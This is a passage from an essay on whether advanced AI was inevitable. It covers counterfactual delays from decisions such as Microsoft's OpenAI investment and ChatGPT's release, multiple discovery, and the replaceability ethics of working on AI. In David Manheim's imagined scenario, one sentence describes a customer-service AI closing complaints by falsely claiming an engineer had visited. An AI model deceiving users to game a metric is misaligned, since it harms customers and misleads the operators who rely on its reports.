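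Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI are unusually well documented because a US antitrust case against Google made an internal email public. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he had once dismissed OpenAI's work but had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train large models with Google's. He thought Microsoft was years behind. Nadella has recalled Bill Gates telling him that he would burn the billion dollars Microsoft was investing.

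OpenAI then had to decide what to do with the computing power. In an interview that MacKenzie quotes, Altman described an almost "religious" belief among OpenAI's founders that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. OpenAI's researchers published their evidence for this, the scaling laws, in January 2020, after the company had raised the money. At DeepMind, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's approach as brute force. So the scaling laws were not the reason for OpenAI's original bet, even if they now make it look obvious.

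There was opposition inside OpenAI as well. henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* quotes Karen Hao's account of it in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of the company. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, wanted to use all of them for a single language model. Many researchers doubted that it would work, and some wanted to increase the scale gradually. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him. (An early employee of Anthropic has called Hao an unreliable source on that company, so Amodei might dispute her account of his role.) OpenAI released the resulting model, GPT-3, in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 had the year before. Outside estimates of the cost of its final training run start at around $5 million.

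If the gradualists had won, a rough calculation gives the delay. MacKenzie cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the computing power behind the leading models has grown at least fourfold a year since the early 2010s. If OpenAI had used a tenth as much for its next model and the field had then grown at the usual rate, it would have needed

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

to catch up. The true figure could be lower, since Google trained a model with 11 billion parameters in 2019 and might have scaled up sooner. It could also be higher, because OpenAI's successes helped to keep the growth rate that high. One to two years is a reasonable conjecture.

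Losing Microsoft's money might have delayed OpenAI by about as long, since very few other companies could have provided such a supercomputer. The field as a whole would probably have been delayed less. Scott's email suggests that Microsoft's leaders wanted to catch up with Google, so if they hadn't funded OpenAI, they would presumably have spent the money on another way to catch up.

### The release of ChatGPT

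OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, AI companies had until then been fairly cautious about releasing new models, and OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a rumor that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. The rumor was false. Anthropic had trained the first version of its own chatbot, Claude, that spring, but by its own account chose to use it for safety research rather than release it widely. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, later said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, so they had no chance to object beforehand.

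Releasing ChatGPT cost little because OpenAI had already trained the model. By one outside estimate, it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but held it back from general use. In December 2022 Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February they announced a rival chatbot, Bard. In April they merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory. Around then Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

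If OpenAI had ignored the rumor, the public would probably have waited only about three to six months longer for a chatbot. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much more capable model, in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. ChatGPT's release may have affected how intensely companies competed much more than when any technology arrived. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." He nevertheless leans toward thinking the race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, and thinks the book's own evidence points to Altman and Musk as the people who triggered it.

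The table separates the record from the guesswork.

| Decision | Documented doubts | Documented cost | Conjectured delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding Hinton and his circle, 1987–2012 | Most AI researchers preferred other methods | About $10 million for the 2004 program | 1–3 years without Hinton; 5 or more without the circle |
| CUDA, 2006 | Investors saw little demand | Nearly all of Nvidia's gross profit | 1–4 years |
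| ImageNet, 2007–09 | A mentor and many colleagues | Over two years' work and most of a laboratory's budget | 1–3 years |
| Thiel's investment in DeepMind, 2010 | A prominent researcher called the plan nonsense | $2.3 million | A few months at most, directly |
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 2019 | Gates expected a loss | $1 billion | 1–2 years for OpenAI, less for the field |
| Training GPT-3 at full scale, 2019–20 | Many OpenAI researchers; DeepMind's leaders | A 10,000-chip supercomputer | 1–2 years |
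| Releasing ChatGPT, 2022 | The board had no say | Little | 3–6 months |

The total delay would have been shorter than the sum of the highest figures, which is well over a decade. If CUDA and ImageNet had both been missing, different people could have worked on replacements at the same time, so the total would have been close to the longer of the two delays. Computing would also have kept getting cheaper, so a field that started late could have caught up quickly.

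But some delays could have lengthened others. By 2011 Li was starting to wonder whether her critics had been right about ImageNet, because two contests had produced little progress. If fast chips had come four years later, she might have given up, and the next person to propose a giant collection of pictures would have had to explain why hers had failed.

### The part played by people who feared AI

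Some of the people who made these decisions thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, and their documented contributions were substantial. Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, invested in DeepMind's later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation also worried about AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million, more than a fifth of what the nonprofit raised from donors. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another funder of safety research, invested in Anthropic's first round in 2021. Some people also went to work for AI developers. Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

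With some sadness, henryaj argues that these people sped up the technology they feared. He has been part of the effective altruism movement, to which many of them also belong, since 2013. He notes that Paul Christiano and Amodei helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a training program then makes the preferred kind more likely. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned models that merely continued a text into helpful assistants. He also cites safety-minded researchers' work on the scaling laws, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. He compares them unfavorably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret and pushed for a bomb only when he thought Germany was building one.

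henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. The record shows that OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that a chatbot needed RLHF. Google had made LaMDA conversational by training it further on examples that people had rated, without reinforcement learning. Removing RLHF might therefore have delayed a good chatbot by only some months. His doubt that anyone else was spending millions on language models is also too strong, given Google's large model of 2019. His case is better on scale itself, because if Hao's account is right, Amodei pushed for the jump to GPT-3 against real resistance.

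Christiano answers that holding back RLHF would at best have created an overhang. People would have underestimated what the models could do for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. This is reasonable for a technique that draws out abilities a model already has, but it doesn't justify building a much larger model, which adds new ones.

Tallinn replies that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would have found ordinary venture capital, perhaps on better terms. He also spends his returns on AI safety. He concedes that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which says people should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. He also grants that sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit. His defense is quite persuasive for 2021, when investors had seen GPT-3, but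 it would be much less so for DeepMind in 2010, when Hassabis had to sell nearly half the company for $2.3 million.

Other defenders argue that if everyone who worried about AI had refused to work on it, the laboratories would have filled up with people who worried less, which would have been worse than losing a little time. The strength of this reply depends on how much time was lost. The invented figures for the inequality *q* × *g* > *m* × *c* give a benefit of 3 points and a harm of half a point for each lost month. If the safety-minded people at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by 18 months, the harm would be 9 points. With a 30 percent chance of leading, the benefit would match that harm only if their leadership lowered the risk by 30 points.

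Anthropic's founding in 2021 may have sped up AI by far fewer months, because OpenAI and Google were already building large models. It probably had some effect, though. If Mallaby is right about the rumor, Anthropic hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT while holding back its own chatbot.

Amodei's 2026 claim that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" could therefore be true of 2026 but not of 2019. In 2019 very few organizations were prepared to spend that much on a language model. By 2026 many were, largely because OpenAI had shown that it worked.

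## What is the evidence that AI would have arrived anyway?

Any estimate of how much later AI would have arrived without Hinton, Nvidia or OpenAI is a guess about how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. The best case for inevitability is that somebody else usually would have. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives three kinds of evidence that technology would take much the same course if history ran again: trends that hold steady whatever people do, inventions that came in the same order on continents with little contact, and inventions that several people made independently. AI's trends depend on spending, and AI didn't develop separately on different continents, so the argument rests mostly on independent invention.

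### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railroad was inevitable once the railroad and the electric motor existed.

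The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples." According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need a special explanation. Often the explanation is that others working on the problem heard about the discovery and stopped. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always describe a lone discovery as an interrupted multiple.

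Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplicated work, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable" for a while.

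A list of multiples also can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that count both kinds. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a shared database, about 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate. If there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else will discover an idea, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else will discover it within twenty years.

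Important ideas attract more people, which raises the chance that someone finds them. If that chance is 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody finds the idea in twenty years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in a body of knowledge would probably be found anyway, but the more minor ones might not be. He thinks the discoveries most easily missed are those that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand. Neural networks fit that description before 2012, when most specialists preferred other methods. Large language models after GPT-3 don't fit it, because many companies could see that they were worth having.

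Wars come closest to a re-run of history because they cut groups of researchers off from one another. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) describes six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States that each derived, in isolation, the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction during the Second World War. But Clancy reports that when the First World War divided scientists, the share of citations going to the other side fell by 85 percent and the two sides' papers grew steadily less alike. In the Cold War, American mathematicians went decades without some Soviet results. The nuclear teams probably converged because they all knew about fission, which scientists had announced openly in 1939, and could all see the formula's value.

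### When are two inventions the same?

The six nuclear formulas rested on different assumptions and emphasized different factors, and four of the teams treated theirs as mere theory. Kelly concludes that the general idea of an invention is inevitable but its particular form isn't. By one count, 23 people invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, so Kelly thinks electric light was bound to come, though not Edison's version.

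Almost any invention or discovery counts as simultaneous if it is described vaguely enough. The patent scholar Mark Lemley claimed in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Howells and Katznelson objected in *Rebuttal Finale* that inventions are often a sequence of related but different steps, and that Lemley had in effect conceded this. Ogburn and Thomas credited five people with the conservation of energy, a standard example, but the historian Thomas Kuhn denied that it was one simultaneous discovery, in a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

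The largest test so far, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), also defines multiple discovery loosely. Li, Lin and Wu searched 40 million journal articles for papers that had displaced their own most-cited source, so that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. They counted papers that had displaced the same source as multiples. Many breakthroughs were multiples by this definition, and a few sources were displaced by a great many papers, which fits Clancy's view that people crowd around promising problems. They concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, and that funding shapes how and when they happen.

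Their method doesn't show that the paired papers were independent, though. One of their main examples pairs Watson and Crick's paper on DNA with Franklin and Gosling's, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. The database also leaves out conference papers, which include AlexNet and most other important AI research.

### The many inventors of backpropagation

AI's clearest case of independent discovery by several people is backpropagation, an efficient way to work out how to adjust a network's parameters. The obvious alternative, testing them one at a time, would have taken 60 million runs of AlexNet for every adjustment. Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to work backward from the error through the calculation, and gets all 60 million answers in one pass. This typically takes only two or three times as much computation as running the network once, according to *Automatic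 differentiation in machine learning* (2015). Anyone who wanted to train a large network therefore had a strong reason to look for a method like it.

Several people found backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Control theorists were using a closely related method by the early 1960s. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the efficient general version to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, which didn't mention neural networks. It traces the method's first use in neural networks to a 1981 paper by Paul Werbos. David Rumelhart worked it out independently in 1982, and David Parker and Yann LeCun published related work in 1985. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery. Rumelhart's 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous. Hinton has called the earlier versions "mainly independent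 inventions", according to Analytics India Magazine.

This is about as strong as evidence of multiple discovery gets, but the same history shows how little an invention can matter if nobody takes it up. Yuxi Liu found in *backstory of backpropagation* that hardly anyone cited Linnainmaa's thesis, which was in Finnish, before the 2010s. Werbos failed for about ten years to get his version published. In the 1960s Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff tried for years to train networks with two layers, but their artificial neurons switched abruptly between two values, so they couldn't use calculus to train both layers. When Rumelhart told Hinton about backpropagation in 1982, Hinton explained why he thought it wouldn't work and then spent more than a year on a slower method. Hinton later asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, and none of the ten students agreed.

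*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) recounts that even after 1986, backpropagation lost ground to a rival method that was better at reading handwritten digits. Somebody would almost certainly have found the algorithm, but it is much less clear that anybody would have kept working on it until computers were fast enough. This history fits Merton's view that repeated discovery is useful because scientists so often fail to notice the first one.

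The use of graphics chips is better evidence, because more than one team had a working system. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, lists groups that had trained image-recognition networks on graphics chips in 2006, 2009 and 2010. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, described a fast and flexible version twenty months before AlexNet's victory. Their Swiss laboratory won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012. One was to recognize 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and Cireşan (2012) reported that the chips had cut training from months to days. The wins didn't persuade the field to adopt the method, but they show that another group already had the right method and hardware. If Krizhevsky had chosen another project instead of AlexNet, the delay would more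 likely have been one year than three.

### How quickly rivals caught up

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its closest rivals released comparable models eleven to twelve months later, Google with Gemini Ultra in February 2024 and Anthropic with Claude 3 Opus in March. The gap is about a year and a half if counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and its developers train it by rewarding chains that lead to correct answers. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched o1 at mathematics and programming.

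Copying something after a demonstration is much easier than inventing it, so such short gaps don't prove that AI was coming anyway, though people often cite them as proof. Once OpenAI showed that a method worked, its rivals knew that money spent on it probably wouldn't be wasted. They could also hire OpenAI's staff, study its models' answers and show investors its sales.

How quickly companies copy a new kind of model is no evidence of how long the world would have waited for the first attempt. Suppose five companies could each build such a model within a year of deciding to. If each has a 10 percent chance per year of trying unprompted, the first attempt comes after about two and a half years on average. If each has a 2 percent chance, the average wait is about ten years, yet in both cases the other four copy the first success within a year.

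Rivals' work before the demonstration is more informative. DeepSeek published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, and later used it to train R1. Reasoning models therefore look like a case of independent invention. The evidence on scale is more mixed. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, three months before OpenAI described GPT-3, which was ten times as large. A month after the GPT-3 paper, Google researchers described a translation model with 600 billion parameters, too soon for it to have been a copy. But that model used only a small fraction of its parameters for each word, and it could only translate. Other companies were clearly building bigger models by 2020, but it is harder to say whether any of them would soon have built a big general-purpose one.

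Fast copying does matter to premise 2 for a company considering withdrawal today, because its rivals already know that the method works. If they are four to twelve months behind, its departure would delay the frontier by roughly that long, or somewhat longer if they had been relying on it to find out what to try next. Amodei's claim that others would get there "nearly as fast" therefore has more support than his essay gives it, at least for a single company in 2026.

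### Large innovations, small ones and computing power

The loss of one inventor could have delayed AI by years if its progress came from a few great inventions, but hardly anyone was essential if it came from hundreds of small improvements.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to greater computing power and the rest to better algorithms. The largest single advance in algorithms was the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which most language models now use. It improved models as much as a 3- to 46-fold increase in computing power would have. The computing power behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so without the transformer, the field would have needed between 10 and 33 months to make up the difference.

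That may understate what the transformer contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with a "retro" one, without the main improvements since 2017, and with an LSTM, the older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the researchers added computing power, whereas many later refinements helped by about the same amount at every size. They concluded that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of the efficiency gains that they could explain, suggesting that algorithmic progress depended heavily on one invention.

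It matters whether somebody else would have invented the transformer. In May 2017, a month before Google's paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also stopped reading word by word, for much the same reason, to make full use of graphics chips, but its design was different. The two systems count as a multiple, meaning the same invention made independently, if the invention is "a network that processes a whole sentence at once", but not if it is the transformer. Nobody knows how well Facebook's design would have worked at a thousand times the size.

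### Sutton, Heilbroner and Bostrom

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would expect the choice of design to matter less than computing power. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, as happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, so built-in knowledge that helps at first later gets in the way.

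If Sutton is right, many researchers could have reached capable AI once they had enough computing power. But he was writing after general methods had outperformed the alternatives, and he chose fields in which they had. His lesson is also about which methods work better, not when anyone will buy the computers to run them.

The economist Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* argued more broadly that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, because each requires knowledge and manufacturing skills that people get from earlier ones. Nobody could have built a nuclear power station before mastering electricity. As evidence, he cited cases of several people making the same discovery independently, and how few inventions came far ahead of their time. But he thought technology drives society most strongly in a particular period, when markets have set technical change loose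 and institutions for controlling it are still rudimentary. On this view, the pressure to adopt inventions depends partly on institutions, which people can change.

Bostrom's completion conjecture, with its condition that development doesn't effectively cease, is the most careful of these claims but the hardest to use in an argument about the next few years. He argues that general progress eventually makes a neglected technology so easy that even a tiny effort is enough to develop it. He acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult however long people worked on it, or people might never develop something they could have developed, even while the rest of science continued. A permanent worldwide refusal to build AGI would be an example of the second. The conjecture sets no deadline, so a fifty-year pause wouldn't contradict it.

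### A history without safety-minded companies

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, has imagined a history in which nobody took AGI seriously. In it, Yudkowsky never influences anyone, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. AlexNet still wins the ImageNet competition, and the transformer still comes out of machine translation research. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs develop language models as dull products for cloud-computing customers, and nobody talks about making them "general" or much bigger.

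In Manheim's scenario, the models spread through offices in 2025. Their makers skip expensive training on human preferences and treat failures as ordinary bugs. One telecom company's customer-service agent learns to close complaints by telling people that an engineer has already visited. Hobbyists discover that much larger models work much better but can't afford to keep scaling, so the big companies quietly adopt the idea. By the start of 2027, these companies are spending billions of dollars on models that run on that year's hardware. The models jump to what Manheim calls GPT-6 level, and the companies immediately use them in their own businesses, while outsiders think progress has stalled. By the time safety looks urgent, people have already handed over much of their infrastructure and decision-making to AI.

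Manheim himself says this is a story, not evidence. He wrote it to challenge another story, in which removing the people who worried about AI gives the world more time to make it safe. He thinks somebody would eventually have noticed that scaling works, and that a later discovery would have led to faster progress with less caution.

The story's most useful idea is that a delay only helps if somebody uses it. In the inequality *q* × *g* > *m* × *c*, the harm from each lost month, *c*, depends on how much safety research people would have done in that month. If nobody was worried, *c* could be close to zero. This limits how far the story applies to a company founded today, because plenty of people now work on safety and would use the extra time.

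The rapid catch-up is less convincing. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a three-year delay makes it only about 2.3 times cheaper, so most of the jump has to come from companies suddenly spending far more. They would also need a supply of chips, and without an AI boom, manufacturers would have had less reason to expand. Manheim supposes that the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licensed its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. That could have happened, but the speed of the catch-up depends a good deal on it. He may also credit safety-minded companies with too much of the industry's caution, since Google held back LaMDA in 2021.

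### Why "eventually" is easier to defend than "this decade"

Altman said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which very few organizations could have paid. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same training will cost about $100,000 after 25 years and about $100 after 50.

Suppose that every organization able to afford such a project has a 1 percent chance each year of starting it. With three such organizations, the chance that at least one starts within a decade is 26 percent. With 1,000, at least one will almost certainly start within a year. AGI may need far more computing power than GPT-4 did, but needing 1,000 times as much would delay this outcome by only 25 years. The calculation assumes that prices keep falling and that the 1,000 organizations decide independently, which they wouldn't if an effective law or a shared taboo restrained them all.

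Cheaper computing explains much less over a single decade. At the same rate, prices fall only sixteenfold in ten years, while the computing power behind leading models, growing fourfold a year, increases about a millionfold. The remaining factor of roughly 65,000 has to come mostly from people deciding to buy more chips, design them specially for AI and run them for longer. Several of the early decisions were unpopular.

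People have now made many of these decisions, so AGI this decade is much more likely now, in 2026, than it was in 2010. The table covers the five senses of "inevitable" as they stand today.

| Somebody will build AGI... | Evidence for | Evidence against | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| At some point, if science carries on | Ever cheaper computing; repeated invention of the main methods; Bostrom's conjecture | A lasting worldwide refusal would prevent it | Strong |
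| This century | A thousandfold fall in the cost of computing every 25 years would let many more groups try | Prices might stop falling; governments might keep a long pause in force | Fairly strong |
| This decade | Rapid recent progress; rivals a year or less behind one another | Most of the growth in computing power came from spending, which people could cut | Good as a forecast, weak as a claim that nobody could stop it |
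| By the present technical route | Several teams trained networks on graphics chips before AlexNet; Sutton's bitter lesson | Hooker's hardware lottery; heavy dependence on the transformer | Moderate for large neural networks, weak for any particular design |
| Under the present degree of competition | Large rewards; fast copying | Particular founders and investors created several of the competitors; institutions can change the pressure to compete | Weak |

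## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

Even if somebody is certain to build AGI this decade, whatever any one person or company does, that alone doesn't make it right to help. People who think it does usually rely on the replaceability argument, the claim that an act does little harm because someone else would have done it anyway. Philosophers were debating this argument by the 1970s, often using chemical weapons as the example.

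### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health rules out many jobs. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the job and the laboratory will exist whether or not George refuses, and that the post will otherwise go to another young chemist without such scruples, who will probably push the research harder than George would.

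A consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results, will tell George to take the job because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams was attacking utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, and he thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer.

Someone who believes in a duty not to take part in wrongdoing will say George should refuse, because a rival's willingness to do wrong doesn't make it less wrong for George. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) gives a starker example, arguing that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does.

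This answer carries over to AI only if building AI is itself wrong. Much of what AI companies sell is useful, so the most plausible wrong is exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent. That is a serious charge against a builder who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. It is much weaker against one with good reasons to think the chance is negligible, but that builder doesn't need the replaceability argument.

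Williams's own objection is about integrity. He argues that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions rather than other people's. George's opposition to chemical warfare is one of his deepest commitments, and the utilitarian tells him to set it aside because of how a stranger would behave in his place. The objection depends on George's own commitments, so a chemist who saw nothing wrong with the research could take the post and keep his integrity. People in AI who appeal to integrity therefore won't all reach the same answer. A researcher who has devoted her career to preventing an AI catastrophe might feel that leaving the company where she can do most about it would betray her commitments.

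Consequentialists who dislike telling George to take the job can look for further effects that would change the answer, such as his guilt or the example he sets. Williams doubts that these will help. If taking the job has the best results, then George's guilt is irrational by their own standard and shouldn't count for much. George is also too obscure for his example to influence anyone.

### Glover on making no difference

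Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist view in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). He knew that "someone else would have done it" could excuse contract killers and concentration camp guards, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. Most of us wouldn't accept the excuse from either. But he thought anyone who judges acts by their results would find it very hard to rebut, so he looked for cases in which it is untrue.

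Glover distinguished the claim "my act makes only a small difference" from the claim "my act makes no difference at all". To test the first claim, he imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, he has plainly done harm. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has hurt no one, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, which he called the principle of divisibility.

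AI researchers sometimes reason like the bandits. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) quotes an anonymous expert who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the field. But 1/6,000 of a very large harm is still large. If the work of those 6,000 people created a 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people, an equal share would be about 130,000 expected deaths each. This calculation is crude because the last person to join a crowded field probably adds less than the average. The expert argued more convincingly that what a worried researcher learned in such a job could later help safety more than the job had harmed it. The expert also said that the point about small contributions did not apply to large laboratories or funders.

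Glover had several replies to the claim that an act makes no difference at all. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead, whereas his replacement probably wasn't choosing between jobs on that basis. Refusing on principle may slightly change what other scientists think is acceptable, and it lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job can also corrupt him. Glover imagined a scientist who accepts the post planning to work as slowly as he can without being fired. He would have to deceive his employer every day, and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. George has the same problem, because his taking the job slows the research only if he holds back.

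Glover thought people often overlook what he called spirals. In a run on a currency, each sale lowers confidence a little, which leads others to sell and lowers confidence further. One person's decision can therefore matter because of how many people copy it, though it is usually hard to predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

Glover accepted the excuse if none of these effects outweighed the benefits of taking the job. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objected that people who follow this principle keep their own hands clean while others will probably suffer for it. George's clear conscience would not help the victims if he refused the job and his rival developed a deadlier gas.

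Glover also thought that people who accept the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it, because others will use it carelessly. AI companies have accepted it openly, and Anthropic put its version in a published constitution. Even a company with no interest in safety can repeat "someone else will build it".

### Replacing one worker

80,000 Hours helped to popularize the replaceability argument among people choosing careers, and later apologized for having sometimes oversimplified it. The original example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't taken the job, another surgeon would have saved many of the same patients, so she has made less difference than it seems. Early on, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect was close to zero, and used this as a partial defense of taking harmful jobs. By 2015 it had concluded that the argument shows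 only that the true effect is smaller than the apparent one, not how much smaller. Someone who takes a very harmful job may therefore still do a great deal of harm, even if a replacement would have done some of it anyway.

Economics gives a rough way to estimate how much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) asks how many extra jobs come into being when one more person joins a field. The newcomer pushes pay down very slightly. Some employers respond by hiring more people, and some workers respond by leaving for other fields. Suppose that for a given small fall in pay, employers would hire *d* more people and *s* workers would leave. Then, in the simplest model,

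extra jobs = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

If *d* and *s* are equal, one more worker adds half a job. If employers would hire three more people for every one who left, the newcomer adds three-quarters of a job. Where licenses fix the number of posts, as in British medical training at the time, the newcomer adds close to zero jobs. The newcomer may add close to one job in very specialized work, where employers can't find enough suitable people and would otherwise leave the post empty.

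Research at a frontier developer probably resembles the specialized case. 80,000 Hours noted in 2024 that the leading AI companies paid very well and hired fast, which suggests they were short of talented people. But AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, so an extra programmer may matter less than before.

A replacement may also be less able, since companies usually try to offer a job to the best candidate first. This gives someone with an offer a reason to accept if the job is on a safety team, but a reason to refuse if the work is harmful, because a more able person would do more harm.

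Williams's story also leaves out what the rival does next. If George takes the post, the more zealous chemist still needs a job and may well find one in another weapons laboratory. George would then have slowed the work at his own laboratory but sped it up at another. The same can happen in AI, where a few companies recruit from the same small group of people. If a careful researcher takes a job at one company, a less careful one may go to its competitor instead.

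### Ten companies

A company that says "someone else will build it" is predicting what its rivals will do, and they may be predicting the same about it. Suppose ten companies are building AGI. Each thinks the race is dangerous and would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each will stay in the race as long as at least five of the other nine do. If one company left, the other nine would carry on, so each can truthfully say that it couldn't stop AGI by leaving. All ten therefore stay, and together they cause the outcome that each calls unavoidable.

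| Other companies about to leave | If this company stays | If this company leaves too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The race goes on | The race goes on with one company fewer |
| 4 | The race goes on with six companies | The remaining five stop as well |
| 5 to 9 | Everyone stops | Everyone stops |

Once five of the ten companies have left the race, the rest stop too. None of the ten then has a reason to start again, so "someone else will build it" is false, even though the technology, money and engineers are all still there.

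A company that doesn't know its rivals' plans can't be sure that its departure would make no difference. Suppose the race carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that this falls to zero if everyone stops. Suppose too that this company is more careful than the rest, so that if it leaves and they carry on, the chance rises to 21 percent. Let *p* be the probability that exactly four others are about to leave. Leaving then lowers the risk on average if

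20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is more than about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a company can be almost certain that leaving would achieve nothing and still have good reason to leave.

Glover rejected the idea that we should decide how to act by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. A country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did might be destroyed if no other country disarmed. Similarly, a careful AI company that quit alone could leave the field to worse ones. But a company that stays only because the others do would lose very little by publicly promising to stop if they stop. If it won't make that promise, it presumably has other reasons for staying, such as profit.

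The example depends on all ten companies staying for the same reason. If an eleventh company would build AGI whatever the others did, AGI would arrive even if the ten left, though perhaps more slowly. So real developers' reasons for continuing matter a good deal.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said the companies were racing toward AI that improves itself and that he was leaving the industry.

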